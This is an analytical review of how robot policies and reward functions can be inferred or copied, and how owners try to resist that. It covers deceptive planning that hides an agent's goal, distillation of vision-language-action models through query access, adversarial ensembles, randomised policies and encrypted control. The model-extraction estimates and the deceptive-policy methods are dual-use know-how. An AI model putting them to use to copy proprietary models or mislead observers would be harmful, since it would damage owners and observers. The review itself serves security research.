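An owner who accepts that people will watch can train a policy to mislead them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, considered an observer who knows a list of possible rewards, such as three destinations in a city, and wants to know which is the real one. For each candidate $r_i$, this observer adds up how much value the actions so far have given away:

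$$\Delta_i = \sum_t \Big( Q_i(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a} Q_i(s_t,a) \Big)$$

The observer then gives each candidate a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{\Delta_i}$. An optimal route to a destination gives $\Delta_i = 0$, and detours make $\Delta_i$ negative.

Liu and colleagues proposed two ways to confuse this observer. In the ambiguity model, the agent takes whichever action leaves the observer least certain, choosing only among those that bring it closer to its real goal. It ignores a decoy once an action would lead away from that decoy. In the irrationality model, the agent gives some weight to actions that make little sense for any of the candidates.

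On simulated maps, both models made the real destination harder to identify, but only moderately. Liu and colleagues subtracted the probability that the observer gave to the real destination from the probability it gave to the most likely decoy, then averaged the difference over the route. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model and −0.009 for the more irrational of the irrationality model's two settings. Even in the last case, the real destination was very slightly ahead on average. Hiding the destination also made the journey longer, and under the irrationality model it was in some cases more than four times the length of the shortest route.

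They also showed routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people did little better than chance even when the agent was honest. This kind of deception no longer works at the end of a journey, because the observer can see where the agent has stopped.

The ambiguity model also needs accurate values for every candidate reward. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found it ineffective when the agent has to learn those values from experience, because training mostly explores direct routes and the agent learns little about the odd routes it must take to deceive. Their version trains by following the deceptive policy itself, and also works with continuous actions. In path-planning tests, it did about as well as the ambiguity model did when given full knowledge of the environment.

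An IRL attacker normally watches many journeys, and Chirra and colleagues argue that deception designed for a single journey reveals the reward over several. They also prove that one natural alternative, making the policy as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a minimum, fails against maximum-entropy IRL. The most random policy that meets the minimum is exactly the maximum-entropy policy for the true reward multiplied by some positive number $\lambda$. An attacker who fits the maximum-entropy model therefore recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, whatever minimum the owner chose.

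In the example with two paths, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces how often the arm takes the better path from 73% to 62%, and setting it to 0.1 reduces it to 52.5%. The arm still takes the better path more often than the other. To tell this with reasonable confidence, an attacker would need roughly 20 recorded attempts at 73%, 70 at 62% and 1,600 at 52.5%.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the victim's exact behaviour. Chirra and colleagues offer a bound for attackers with a limited number of recordings, but it is informative only when the recordings outnumber the possible policies. This makes it useless in practice, because even a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves from each has about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies.

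Chirra and colleagues' method trains the agent with an "anti-reward", which rewards it for taking bad trajectories as long as its average reward on the real task stays above a limit. The attacker then infers that those trajectories are valuable. They report that this hid the reward better than random or differentially private policies on several benchmarks, including against two attackers who allowed for deception. A patrol can tolerate a few pointless detours, but a robot arm that was sometimes clumsy on purpose would be harder to sell. An attacker who only wanted to know that the arm should end up at the cup could also still see that.

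### Radars that mislead an inquisitive target

Research on radars has produced a defence with a different mathematical basis. A modern radar can adjust how it uses its limited power in response to what its target does. If the target's operators work out the radar's priorities or limits, they can jam it more effectively. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how a radar could prevent this.

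Their attacker uses an idea from consumer economics. If a customer buys apples when they could have afforded pears, they presumably like apples at least as much. Each purchase at new prices adds another comparison. Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which a list of purchases is consistent with a customer who always buys the best basket they can afford, and shows how to construct preferences that explain the purchases. The result is a set of possible preferences, for the same reason that IRL cannot identify a single reward. The radar's attacker has an advantage over someone who films a robot, because the target can present the radar with new "prices" at any time by changing its movements or interference.

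Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what the radar is maximising and wants to find its power budget. The true budget satisfies all the attacker's consistency conditions with a margin that indicates how strongly the data support that budget. To reduce this margin, the radar behaves as if its budget were slightly different in each round, choosing the smallest changes that cut the margin by a fraction $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ the radar behaves honestly, and at $\eta = 1$ the true budget no longer fits the data.

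In a numerical example with 100 rounds, more concealment required larger departures from the true budget, but Pattanayak and colleagues report that small departures were enough to disrupt the inference badly. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), a longer paper by the same three researchers, also covers radars that hide their priorities from an attacker with noisy measurements, and reaches a similar conclusion from simulated examples. A radar with a physical power limit could only pretend to have less power than it does, so it would have fewer disguises available.

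These results depend on the attacker being unaware of the masking, which the longer paper assumes. It also assumes that the radar knows the attacker's inference method. An attacker who expected small deviations could accept budgets that narrowly fail the test, and the true budget would be among them. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the contest between a masking radar and a suspicious attacker to future work.

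### How close this comes to a deployed robot

None of these experiments recovered the reward of a robot in commercial use. Prakash and colleagues worked with grids of at most 100 squares, Pan and colleagues with small floor plans and simulated machines, and the radar results come from formulas and simulations. Fan and colleagues attacked a physical robot, a laboratory vehicle, but their attacker knew the reward and inferred only a limit.

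A thief would mainly want a reward to train another machine, and this use has been tested even less. Prakash and colleagues measured how far their recovered rewards were from the true ones but didn't train new policies on them. A thief needs only a reward that produces good behaviour on the new robot, even if it differs from the true one. The cup example shows that a reward can fit every recording and still fail on a new robot.

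A growing class of robots may have no reward to steal, because engineers who train a policy to imitate human demonstrations don't need to write a reward. IRL would still return a reward that fits the robot's behaviour, and it might be useful for training, but it wouldn't be a secret the owner held.

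## Whether large robot models can be copied

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers train them mainly by imitation, so a thief would usually want the policy itself rather than a reward function. A VLA model is worth much more than a policy that balances a pole, but it can also do much more, and a thief has to record any behaviour they want the copy to reproduce.

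### What a customer can record

Research models often come with open weights. Production models are usually private versions that a supplier has adapted with its own robot data and data from its customers' tasks. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to supply a private model, either as a remote service or as a sealed software package that runs on the customer's site.

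Someone with open weights already has the policy and doesn't need to copy its behaviour, so the owner's concern is what people do with it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, warn that others can modify or sell an openly released model without permission. They say that many companies keep their models closed because no practical protection exists, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Open models also give a thief a capable starting point for copying a closed one.

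A customer of a remote service sends camera images and an instruction and receives a chunk of several actions. For a single arm, each action is typically seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The supplier sees every request and can charge for it, store it or refuse it.

The sealed package takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs. The customer can't read the weights or retrain the model, but can query it as fast as the hardware allows. The supplier won't know how many queries the customer has sent unless the package sends back usage data.

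Both kinds of customer therefore have query access, and their data are unusually easy to use. Each chunk of actions comes with the images and instruction that produced it, whereas someone watching the robot would have to guess which observation an action was based on. A model may produce 32 numbers per action, but a single arm uses only seven of them, and a thief with the same kind of arm needs only those seven.

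### Copies made with permission

No preprint appears to describe extracting a VLA model through black-box access. That doesn't show it hasn't happened, since a company that had copied a competitor's model would be unlikely to publish the method. Researchers have studied black-box sabotage more than theft. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) calls black-box access the most realistic threat to deployed VLA models, but it covers attacks that make robots fail, not attacks that copy the models.

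In the closest published test, Liu and colleagues examined whether their watermark would survive copying. They took recorded demonstrations of simulated tasks, kept the images, and replaced the recorded actions with those of a VLA model called π0.5. They then trained a student model on these image-action pairs by behavioural cloning, without a reward. The watermark did not carry over to the student. However, the researchers controlled the original model, and they made the student by adding a small set of trainable weights to an existing model. An outsider might have to start from a less suitable model.

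Other evidence comes from *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. *Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) used two open VLA models from 2024, Octo (93 million parameters) and OpenVLA (7 billion), to train small policies for simulated manipulation tasks. Neither model could do any of the tasks at first, because both had learned only from real robots. After both were fine-tuned on six of the tasks, Octo's success rates ranged from 0% for lifting a peg upright to 90% for pulling a cube, and OpenVLA's from 3% to 92%. A general model could also fail on a thief's robot if its supplier hasn't adapted it to that robot and its cameras.

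The student practises in the simulator. At each step, the teacher receives the same camera image along with an instruction and returns an action. Training maximises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\mu_\theta(s_t) - a_t^{V}\|^2\,\big]$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual objective of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, $\mu_\theta(s_t)$ is the student's average action, and $a_t^{V}$ is the teacher's action. The first term favours actions that earn reward, and the second keeps the student close to the teacher.

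On a cube-picking task, the student succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with 9% for Octo and 6% for OpenVLA. PPO without a teacher also reached about 80%, but more slowly and less steadily. In this case, the teacher reduced the amount of practice the student needed, but the student outperformed the teacher because of the reward. When Jülg and colleagues used a different imitation term that forced a closer match to the teacher, the student did only slightly better than Octo.

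The teacher helped more when the reward came only at the end of an attempt. With that reward, PPO alone failed completely on most of the six tasks, while the students with a teacher learned them. A thief with a simulator may well have only this kind of reward, because checking whether a cube is in the right place is much easier than writing a reward that guides every movement towards it.

Students could benefit from teachers that almost always failed. After a slight change of camera angle, Octo's success rate at pushing a cube fell from 67% to 0%, and OpenVLA's from 27% to 4.5%. Students trained with these teachers still did better than PPO alone, presumably because the teachers' arms moved roughly the right way before failing. In two tasks that required a tool, however, Octo's guidance could hinder learning. Octo did not use the tool, and when PPO was given a reward for using it, PPO learned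 better without Octo's help.

This method runs the teacher model at every practice step, which takes a lot of computation when the teacher is large. Eight copies of OpenVLA on four high-end processors ran considerably slower than Octo on a single cheaper one. On a real robot, OpenVLA produces about four actions a second, so a million practice steps would take one copy of OpenVLA nearly three days.

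### Learning a skill from 45 recordings

An experiment that transfers skills in the opposite direction is more relevant to a thief who has no simulator or reward. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) first used reinforcement learning, with occasional human corrections, to train small specialist policies on a physical robot arm. They then used behavioural cloning to fine-tune OpenVLA and Octo on recordings of the specialists at work. This fine-tuning needed no reward or simulator, although training the specialists had needed a reward.

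After training on 45 recorded attempts by a teacher policy at plugging in a VGA connector, OpenVLA succeeded every time. It needed 300 human demonstrations to do as well. OpenVLA received only the camera image, while the teacher also received the gripper's position, speed and contact forces.

The table compares the specialists with their students on other tests. For the unfamiliar connectors, the specialist score is from the best of three specialists, each trained on a different connector.

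| Test | Specialist | OpenVLA student | Octo student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and placing it in a bowl | 20/20 | 19/20 | 4/20 |
| The same with a new object and background | 1/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| Plugging in four unfamiliar connectors | 49/80 | 73/80 | 50/80 |

The OpenVLA student nearly matched the specialist on the familiar task and did far better with a new object, because it already had general abilities that the specialist lacked. Octo did badly at placing objects in a bowl, and Xu and colleagues found that it couldn't fit its training data closely. A thief's results would therefore depend heavily on the quality of the open model they started from.

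The students did not closely match the specialists' behaviour. They worked more slowly, and the OpenVLA student sometimes dropped an object too early, so that it bounced out of the bowl. Xu and colleagues think that the specialist had learned to let go as soon as the object cleared the rim, and that the student copied this habit without the exact timing.

In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the situations from human demonstrations of an insertion task but replaced the human actions with a specialist's. With 25 to 75 demonstrations, this raised the student's success rate by more than 50%, though complete recordings of the specialist worked better. A thief could do something similar by demonstrating a task clumsily, sending the images to the victim model, and training on the actions it returns, without the victim ever controlling a robot.

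More recent methods make better use of a teacher's help. In *TILDE* (2026), the student controls the robot until the system detects a failure. The teacher, a large pretrained robot model, then takes over, and the system adds successful recoveries to the student's training data without human supervision. In one example, a real robot folds a dishcloth. A customer with a licensed model could use this method to collect examples of the situations their copy handles badly.

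*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) transfers skills from specialists into a VLA model, as Xu and colleagues did, but also uses each specialist's estimates of how valuable different actions are. At difficult moments, the method samples several action chunks and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. It would be harder for a thief to use, because an ordinary customer receives only actions and not the value estimates.

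### What a copy would cost

In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) suggest two reasons why distillation may not appeal to a thief, but they did not test either. First, developers often train the most valuable policies on huge and varied datasets, sometimes from many kinds of robot. A thief with one or a few robots, or a metered service, might be unable to collect enough data at a reasonable price. Second, distillation is imperfect, so the copy often performs worse and is worth less. The three authors also accept that distillation might remove their watermark.

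The first argument is convincing if the thief wants to copy everything the model can do. OpenVLA learned from about 970,000 recorded episodes. If each episode lasts ten seconds, the robot takes ten actions a second, and each request returns ten actions, recording as many episodes from a victim model would take 9.7 million requests and about 112 days of continuous movement by one robot. Ten robots could finish in under two weeks. Variety would be a bigger problem than time, because a few arms in one room would mostly produce similar episodes, while the original data came from many places and robots.

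A thief who wants only one skill needs far less data. On the same assumptions, 45 recordings take 450 requests and seven and a half minutes of movement. *Stealthy Imitation* needed 5 million queries to copy a policy for a simulated hopping robot, but that attacker had no pretrained model and didn't know which sensor readings were plausible. A request limit low enough to stop this thief would also stop normal use, because on these assumptions a working robot sends 450 requests in under eight minutes.

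A thief might also want to copy many skills but not the whole model. If 100 skills each took 45 recordings, the robot would have to move for 12.5 hours, plus the time to set up the objects for each attempt. A company could afford this, and the copy could be a useful product even with only a small part of the original's abilities.

These estimates may be too low. The 45 recordings came from a specialist model trained to do one thing quickly and reliably, and a general model would probably be less consistent. The thief could discard failed attempts, but might need more recordings of the successful ones. The experiments done with permission don't show how many more, because none is reported to have copied a closed VLA model with only a customer's access.

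Amir and colleagues' second argument is that the copy will perform worse, but this is a weaker argument when only a single skill is copied. The OpenVLA student almost matched the specialist on the task it had learned, and Jülg and colleagues' students surpassed their teachers with the help of a reward. Loss of performance matters more to someone who wants a broad copy and can't test or correct every skill.

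However, a skill that is easy to copy may also be easy to learn without copying. If a human demonstration takes a minute, the 300 that OpenVLA needed for the VGA connector take five hours. Copying the specialist would save only a few hours, which is little reason to break a contract. It would save more where human demonstrations aren't good enough. For an unfamiliar USB-C connector, OpenVLA reached only 90% with 900 human demonstrations, but 100% with 150 recordings of specialists using other connectors. A thief would gain most from skills that took the owner a long time to make reliable, and a factory might pay a supplier for those skills.

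### The precedent of chatbots

According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), major AI companies have repeatedly reported industry-scale distillation of their models. Distillation is a simple method in which the copier sends many prompts to a chatbot, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The reports come from companies that would lose from this copying, and one of the paper's authors works at OpenAI.

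Distillation doesn't always work, even for text. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small language models on three larger models' answers to mathematics questions, and kept the 19 that did better than before the training.

Data for copying a robot model are harder to obtain than data for copying a chatbot. Someone copying a chatbot can download thousands of questions and send them from any computer. A robot's next camera image depends on what it has just done, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Jülg and colleagues say that new robot data are costly because people usually have to control the robot remotely to record them. A thief who records the victim model controlling a robot doesn't need a person to operate it, but still needs the robot, the objects and someone to reset them.

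An attacker could avoid most of this expense by replaying public recordings of robots to a remote service. Liu and colleagues' test was similar, although its demonstrations matched the tasks and robot the model had been trained on. Recordings from other laboratories use different cameras and arms. Octo's performance collapsed after a small change of camera angle, which suggests that a model's outputs for such recordings could be poor. Newer models may handle such images better, which would make them easier to copy using public recordings.

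Chatbot companies look for copying partly by monitoring requests. Rawat and colleagues mention request metadata and links between internet addresses as signals. A company that offers a robot model as a remote service could do the same, but 450 requests for one task would look like a normal morning's use. If the model runs in a sealed package on the customer's site, the supplier may have no requests to inspect.

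Where monitoring can't prevent copying, a supplier of robot models could use contracts to forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs. Rawat and colleagues say that legal constraints limit distillation between US companies, and they relied partly on this to choose models unlikely to have learned from one another. The wording of a ban would matter, because a factory that copies one skill for its own production line doesn't obviously compete with the supplier. The ban would also bind only those who had agreed to it. To enforce it, the supplier would need evidence of copying, perhaps from a watermark that survives distillation.

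## Policies and controllers designed to resist copying

Contracts and request limits are meant to control what a customer does with a policy. An owner can instead change the policy itself so that a copier learns little from recordings of it, or hide the numbers that pass through it. Researchers have proposed sets of policies that contradict one another, policies that choose at random between nearly equal actions, and controllers that compute on encrypted numbers. The contradictory and random policies are also meant to hinder people who only watch a policy act. Giving random answers to impossible sensor readings doesn't hinder these people, because they don't send the policy any readings.

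### Policies that contradict one another

Zhan and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an owner should train several policies for the same task, which they call an adversarial policy ensemble. Before each attempt, the owner's system draws one policy at random and uses it until the attempt ends. Each policy does the task reasonably well, but in many states they take different actions. The observer doesn't know which policy was in control, so a clone of the pooled recordings learns a mixture:

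$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is one of the owner's policies, and $p(i \mid s)$ is the probability that this policy was in control when the robot was in state $s$. Training looks for policies whose mixture does badly:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ensemble}}[R] \ge \alpha$$

where $R$ is the return and $\alpha$ is the lowest average return the owner will accept. In practice, Zhan and colleagues maximise the ensemble's return minus $\beta$ times the mixture's. In each round, they run the ensemble normally and make the actions that worked well more likely. They also simulate the clone by drawing a new policy at every step, and make the actions that worked well for it less likely.

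A mixture of policies can fail even when each policy works. Suppose a robot has to leave a corridor of nine squares with a door beyond each end. One policy always walks to the left door and the other always walks to the right. From a random starting square, each takes five steps on average. A copy that picks left or right with equal probability in every square takes about 18 steps, because it wanders back and forth. Mixing can be worse with continuous commands. If one policy steers 30 degrees left around a pillar and the other steers 30 degrees right, a copy trained to minimise squared error steers straight into the pillar.

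The only test used a simulated ten-by-ten grid. The agent starts in a random square and has to reach one corner, losing a point per step. The best possible policy averages a score of −9. Zhan and colleagues trained ensembles of two policies and cloned them from a million recorded steps.

| Ensemble | Owner's average score | Clone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary training, stopped at a similar score | −16.74 | −16.67 |
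| Ordinary training, stopped very early | −44.59 | −44.52 |

The clone of the adversarial ensemble took nearly three times as many steps as the original policies. But the original policies themselves took 80% more steps than necessary, which is a lot for policies that Zhan and colleagues call near-optimal.

### Pooling alone shouldn't hurt a clone

With plentiful recordings, a clone can succeed in the corridor, although Zhan and colleagues call their ensembles "non-clonable" and stress that the clone failed even with many recordings. The leftward policy passes through the square beside the left door on every attempt, while the rightward policy is there only if it starts there, so nine in ten of the actions recorded in that square go left. A copy that takes each action as often as the recordings do in the same square needs exactly five steps on average, the same as the owner's policies.

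The same is true of any task with a fixed set of states, provided every recorded attempt ends at the goal. If a copy chooses actions in each state in the recorded proportions, it visits every state as often, on average, as the pooled policies did. It therefore earns the same average reward, however much the policies contradict one another. Ho and Ermon's GAIL relies on this correspondence between a policy and how often it visits each state.

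The 28-point gap in the grid must therefore have another cause, possibly attempts that never end. Zhan and colleagues count at most 100 steps from any starting square, and in the ensemble they illustrate, a policy stays put indefinitely on some squares right beside the goal. If these squares explain the gap, the protection sometimes makes the owner's own robot stop one step short of its goal. If they don't, the clone can't have reproduced the recorded shares of actions.

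The argument doesn't apply to a copy that averages continuous commands, like the one that hits the pillar. An observer can instead choose a model that represents several behaviours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, covers training objectives that preserve alternative valid behaviours, and policies based on diffusion and flow matching. These policies turn random noise into an action, so the same view of the pillar can lead to a left turn one time and a right turn another.

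An observer can also sort the recordings, because the owner's system keeps one policy for a whole attempt. In the corridor, the observer could group attempts by the door the robot used and train a clone on only one group. They could also keep just the quickest attempts and drop the deliberate detours.

Zhan and colleagues tried training an ensemble against an observer who infers which policy is in control from the attempt so far. In preliminary tests, the resulting policies were either all good or all bad, and in both cases the clone performed about as well as the ensemble. Zhan and colleagues accept that an observer with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

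They also exclude GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning, because both require practice in the environment, which may take a lot of resources. It would take few for an observer with a simulator of the grid. Without using the recordings, this observer could train a new policy with a penalty of one point per step, so that it learns to reach the goal in nine steps instead of the owner's 16.

### Random choices between similar actions

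Behzadan and Hsu suggested in 2019 that random choices between similar actions could make a policy harder to copy. Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, developed and tested the idea. With probability $\delta$, the policy takes its best action, $\pi(s)$. Otherwise, it picks at random among the other actions $\hat a$ that satisfy

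$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,\hat a) < \rho$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\rho$ is the largest loss the owner accepts from one substitution. If no other action qualifies, the policy takes the best one. Over $N$ steps, the expected loss is at most

$$N(1-\delta)\rho$$

With 200 steps, $\delta = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this bound is 3 points. It is only as accurate as the network's estimates. If the network overrates a bad action, the policy can take it, and Piazza and Behzadan stress that their method limits the expected loss, not the true loss.

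They measure an observer's effort by the average number of recordings needed to see the best action in a given state, which is $1/\delta$, or about 1.4 instead of one at $\delta = 0.7$. This assumes that the observer can return to the same state and watch again. It also leaves out the work of identifying the best action, though that isn't hard if the best action is also the most common. With two possible actions and $\delta = 0.7$, an observer who has 15 recordings of a state and picks the more common action is right 95% of the time.

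Piazza and Behzadan also estimate how long an observer would take to collect every possible sequence of best and substituted actions that includes at least one best action. A 200-step attempt has about $10^{60}$ such sequences. No copier needs them all, because a network trained on some states can usually generalise to similar ones.

A more basic weakness of the method is that its limit on the owner's loss of reward also limits the copier's loss. A copy that learns the randomised policy exactly, substitutions included, earns the same average reward as the owner's version. Even at $\delta = 0$, where the policy avoids its best action whenever a substitute qualifies, the copy loses at most $\rho$ per step. An observer can therefore still make a working copy, though it may take more recordings.

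### Three games with substituted actions

Piazza and Behzadan tested the method on CartPole and two Atari games, though they describe all three as Atari games. The table gives one setting per game, with totals over ten episodes. They seem to have swapped the values of $\delta$ and $\rho$ for CartPole, since the policy attempted a substitution on 1,979 of 2,000 steps. The table here swaps them back.

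| Game | $\delta$ | $\rho$ | Steps played | Steps with a substituted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.01 | 0.7 | 2,000 | 1,345 (67%) |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 0.02 | 51,686 | 12,056 (23%) |
| Space Invaders | 0.6 | 0.02 | 26,038 | 10,281 (39%) |

In CartPole, the policy chose the push it rated worse on two steps out of three. It still balanced the pole for 200 steps in each of ten games, the maximum in this version, although the bound allowed it to lose about 139 of the 200 points per game. The choice between left and right evidently mattered little on most steps, so a copier who learned the worse-rated pushes would also have learned to balance the pole.

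The imitators used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), the method from Behzadan and Hsu's attack. Piazza and Behzadan report that imitators given randomised recordings generally scored below those given ordinary recordings in the earlier part of training. DQfD isn't well suited to measuring this delay, because the imitators also practise with the real score, which can correct what they learned badly from the recordings. Randomness might hinder an observer without a simulator more, but Piazza and Behzadan did not test one.

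### Randomness on a physical robot

A game character can change direction at every step without harm. If a robot arm receives 50 commands a second and $\delta$ is 0.7, the arm can make up to 54,000 substitutions an hour, some of which will reverse a motor or jerk the load. The limit $\rho$ accounts for wear, noise and spills only if the reward included them, and rewards in simulation often leave them out.

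The method also requires a list of actions and an estimate of each one's value. Torque is continuous, so the owner would have to choose which torques to consider. A policy trained only on human demonstrations, as many vision-language-action (VLA) models are, has no value estimates. The owner would have to train a separate network to provide them, and that network's errors would affect how the robot moves.

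Small random deviations could also show a copier how the robot recovers. The owner could avoid this by randomising longer-lasting choices instead, such as which side of the table to approach from. But then each recording shows one consistent approach, and the copier can sort the recordings by approach, as they would with recordings of an ensemble.

Zhan and colleagues also warn against deploying unpredictable robots around people. They suggest making the copy unpredictable instead, by training the ensemble against a different measure of usefulness, but have not tested this.

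### Spoiling the recordings

An owner who publishes recordings, for example to support research, could alter the recordings without changing how the robot behaves. Fan and colleagues tried this by adding noise or random behaviour to recordings, but this didn't reliably stop their sabotage attack.

Altering the recordings harmed plain imitation in at least one task. When a simulated drone had to fly in circles, an imitator trained on clean recordings had a return of 740, compared with between −6 and 387 for altered recordings. An owner could therefore publish recordings that are hard to learn from, but honest researchers would have the same difficulty. Altering published recordings also doesn't stop people from recording the robot themselves.

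Some recent work focuses on detecting copied policies rather than preventing copying. In December 2025, Amir and colleagues proposed a watermark meant to help an owner recognise a stolen policy.

### Multiplying numbers without reading them

Encrypted control protects a controller that runs on somebody else's computer, such as a cloud server. The server receives encrypted sensor readings, multiplies them by encrypted controller gains, and returns encrypted commands. Only the machine's own computer, next to the sensors and motors, has the key to decrypt them.

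This requires *homomorphic encryption*, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Teranishi and Kogiso (2023), in *Optimal Security Parameter for Encrypted Control Systems Against Eavesdropper and Malicious Server*, give the ElGamal scheme as an example. It uses a public prime $p$, a public number $g$, a secret key $s$, and $h = g^s \bmod p$, which is also public. To encrypt a number $m$, the sender draws a random number $r$ and computes a pair:

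$$\big(g^r \bmod p,\;\; m\,h^r \bmod p\big)$$

To multiply two encrypted numbers, the server multiplies their first parts together and their second parts together, then takes each product's remainder after division by $p$.

For example, let $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $s = 3$, so $h = 8$. Encrypting a gain of 2 with $r = 4$ gives (16, 4), and encrypting a reading of 3 with $r = 5$ gives (9, 2). The server multiplies the pairs entry by entry, modulo 23, and gets (6, 8). The machine raises 6 to the power $s$ to get 9, then divides 8 by 9, both modulo 23. The result is 6, the product of the gain and the reading.

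Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits and first scale decimal values to whole numbers, which causes small rounding errors. ElGamal allows only multiplication on encrypted values, so if a command is the sum of several products, the machine decrypts the products and then adds them.

A neural network has to add numbers within each layer before moving on to the next. ElGamal encryption allows a server to multiply encrypted numbers but not add them, so the server would have to send each layer's results back to the machine it controls. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both operations, but the extra computation may be too slow for a robot that needs its commands on time. The example in *Optimal Controller and Security Parameter for Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification* (Teranishi and Kogiso, 2023) has eight gains, while the vision-language-action (VLA) model OpenVLA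 has seven billion parameters.

### Security in samples and years

In *Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems*, Teranishi, Sadamoto and colleagues (2021) asked how strong a control system's encryption has to be. Their attacker intercepts encrypted readings, breaks the encryption, and estimates from the results how the controlled machine moves. More readings improve the estimate but take longer to decrypt. The researchers call a system secure if nobody can estimate its dynamics accurately enough within its working life.

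The owner sets an acceptable error $\gamma_c$ and a period of protection $\tau_c$. Let $\gamma(N)$ be a lower limit on the attacker's expected squared error with $N$ readings. Let $\tau(N,\lambda)$ be the time needed to decrypt them, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the encryption in bits. The system is secure if no $N$ satisfies both

$$\gamma(N) < \gamma_c \quad \text{and} \quad \tau(N,\lambda) \le \tau_c$$

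If the system changes its key at every time step, the attacker has to break each reading separately, and

$$\tau(N,\lambda) = \frac{2^\lambda N}{\Upsilon}$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the number of operations the attacker's computer performs per second. If the key never changes, $N$ drops out of the formula, because breaking one reading exposes all the others.

In a simulated system with four state variables, Teranishi and Kogiso required an attacker's average squared error to stay at or above one millionth for ten years, assuming the attacker had the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The attacker would need 785,569 readings to reach that accuracy. Meeting the requirement takes 87 bits of security with a fixed key, but only 68 if the keys change. For the schemes they considered, changing the keys therefore reduces the key length needed from 1,031 bits to 589, which reduces the computation at each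 step.

### What a camera can learn

The weakness of this protection for a visible machine is clearest with a single number, such as a cart's distance from its target. Suppose the distance follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the command and $w_t$ is random noise. Without control, the distance would grow by 20% at each step. The controller sets $u_t = -0.7\,x_t$, so

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$$

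and the distance halves at each step, apart from the noise. An observer who knows the distances can plot each one against the one before and fit a line. Its slope estimates the 0.5, which is called the closed-loop coefficient, $A$. For a system with one state variable, Teranishi and Kogiso's limit on the squared error becomes

$$\gamma(N) = \frac{1-A^2}{N-1}$$

With $A = 0.5$ and $N = 300$, this is 0.0025, which gives a typical error of about 0.05. The size of the noise does not affect the result because larger disturbances also produce larger movements to learn from.

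An eavesdropper on the network has to decrypt about 300 readings to estimate the coefficient this well. To prevent that for ten years against the Fugaku supercomputer, the owner would need 79 bits of security with changing keys. Someone with a camera can measure the distance directly and, at ten measurements a second, collect 300 samples in half a minute, however long the key is. The definition of security in these papers doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes the attacker works from encrypted data.

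Measurement errors bias the observer's estimate. If their variance is a tenth of the variance of the distance, a simple line fit settles at about 0.45 instead of 0.5, however long the observer watches. An observer who knows the camera's accuracy can correct for this.

A copier can predict the cart's motion from the coefficient of 0.5 alone, but needs the gain to copy the controller. If the copier knows from the specifications, or from tests on a similar cart, that the uncontrolled factor is 1.2 and that each command adds its full value to the cart's next state, they can subtract 1.2 from 0.5 to get a gain of −0.7. An error of 0.05 would matter little, because any gain between −2.2 and −0.2 keeps this cart stable.

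The owner's choice of controller affects how long someone with a camera must film to reach a given accuracy. Teranishi and Kogiso choose the gains that maximize $\gamma(N)$, which also makes disturbances die out quickly. For the cart, the best gain is −1.2, which makes the coefficient zero. An observer then needs about 400 samples instead of 300 for the same accuracy, or ten more seconds of film. With a sluggish controller whose coefficient is 0.9, fewer than 80 samples are enough.

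An attacker who can also send commands learns faster. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because anyone with the public key can encrypt their own commands. *Sample Identifying Complexity of Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification* (Teranishi and Kogiso, 2022) shows that the limit on the attacker's error falls as the injected commands grow relative to the noise.

Encrypted control still helps against the server's operator or someone who breaks into the server. The server stores the controller's gains only in encrypted form, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. Encrypted control is most useful where nobody outside can see the machine, for example inside a chemical plant. It protects less against a customer who owns the robot, because the key is kept on the robot's side.

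### Stealing the file

All the attacks based on behaviour produce only an approximation of the policy. Someone who takes the policy's parameter file gets an exact copy, including its mistakes in situations that no recording covers. Owners who run a policy on the robot itself therefore have good reason to encrypt the file.

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) reports an audit of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, carried out for the robot-security company Alias Robotics. He obtained the robot's complete file system and found that the manufacturer had encrypted some configuration files twice. One layer used the same key on every G1, and he recovered that key. The other layer used a key derived from the individual robot's hardware identifiers, and it withstood more than 500 attempts. The robot's main control program also blocked his attempts to inspect it while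 it was running.

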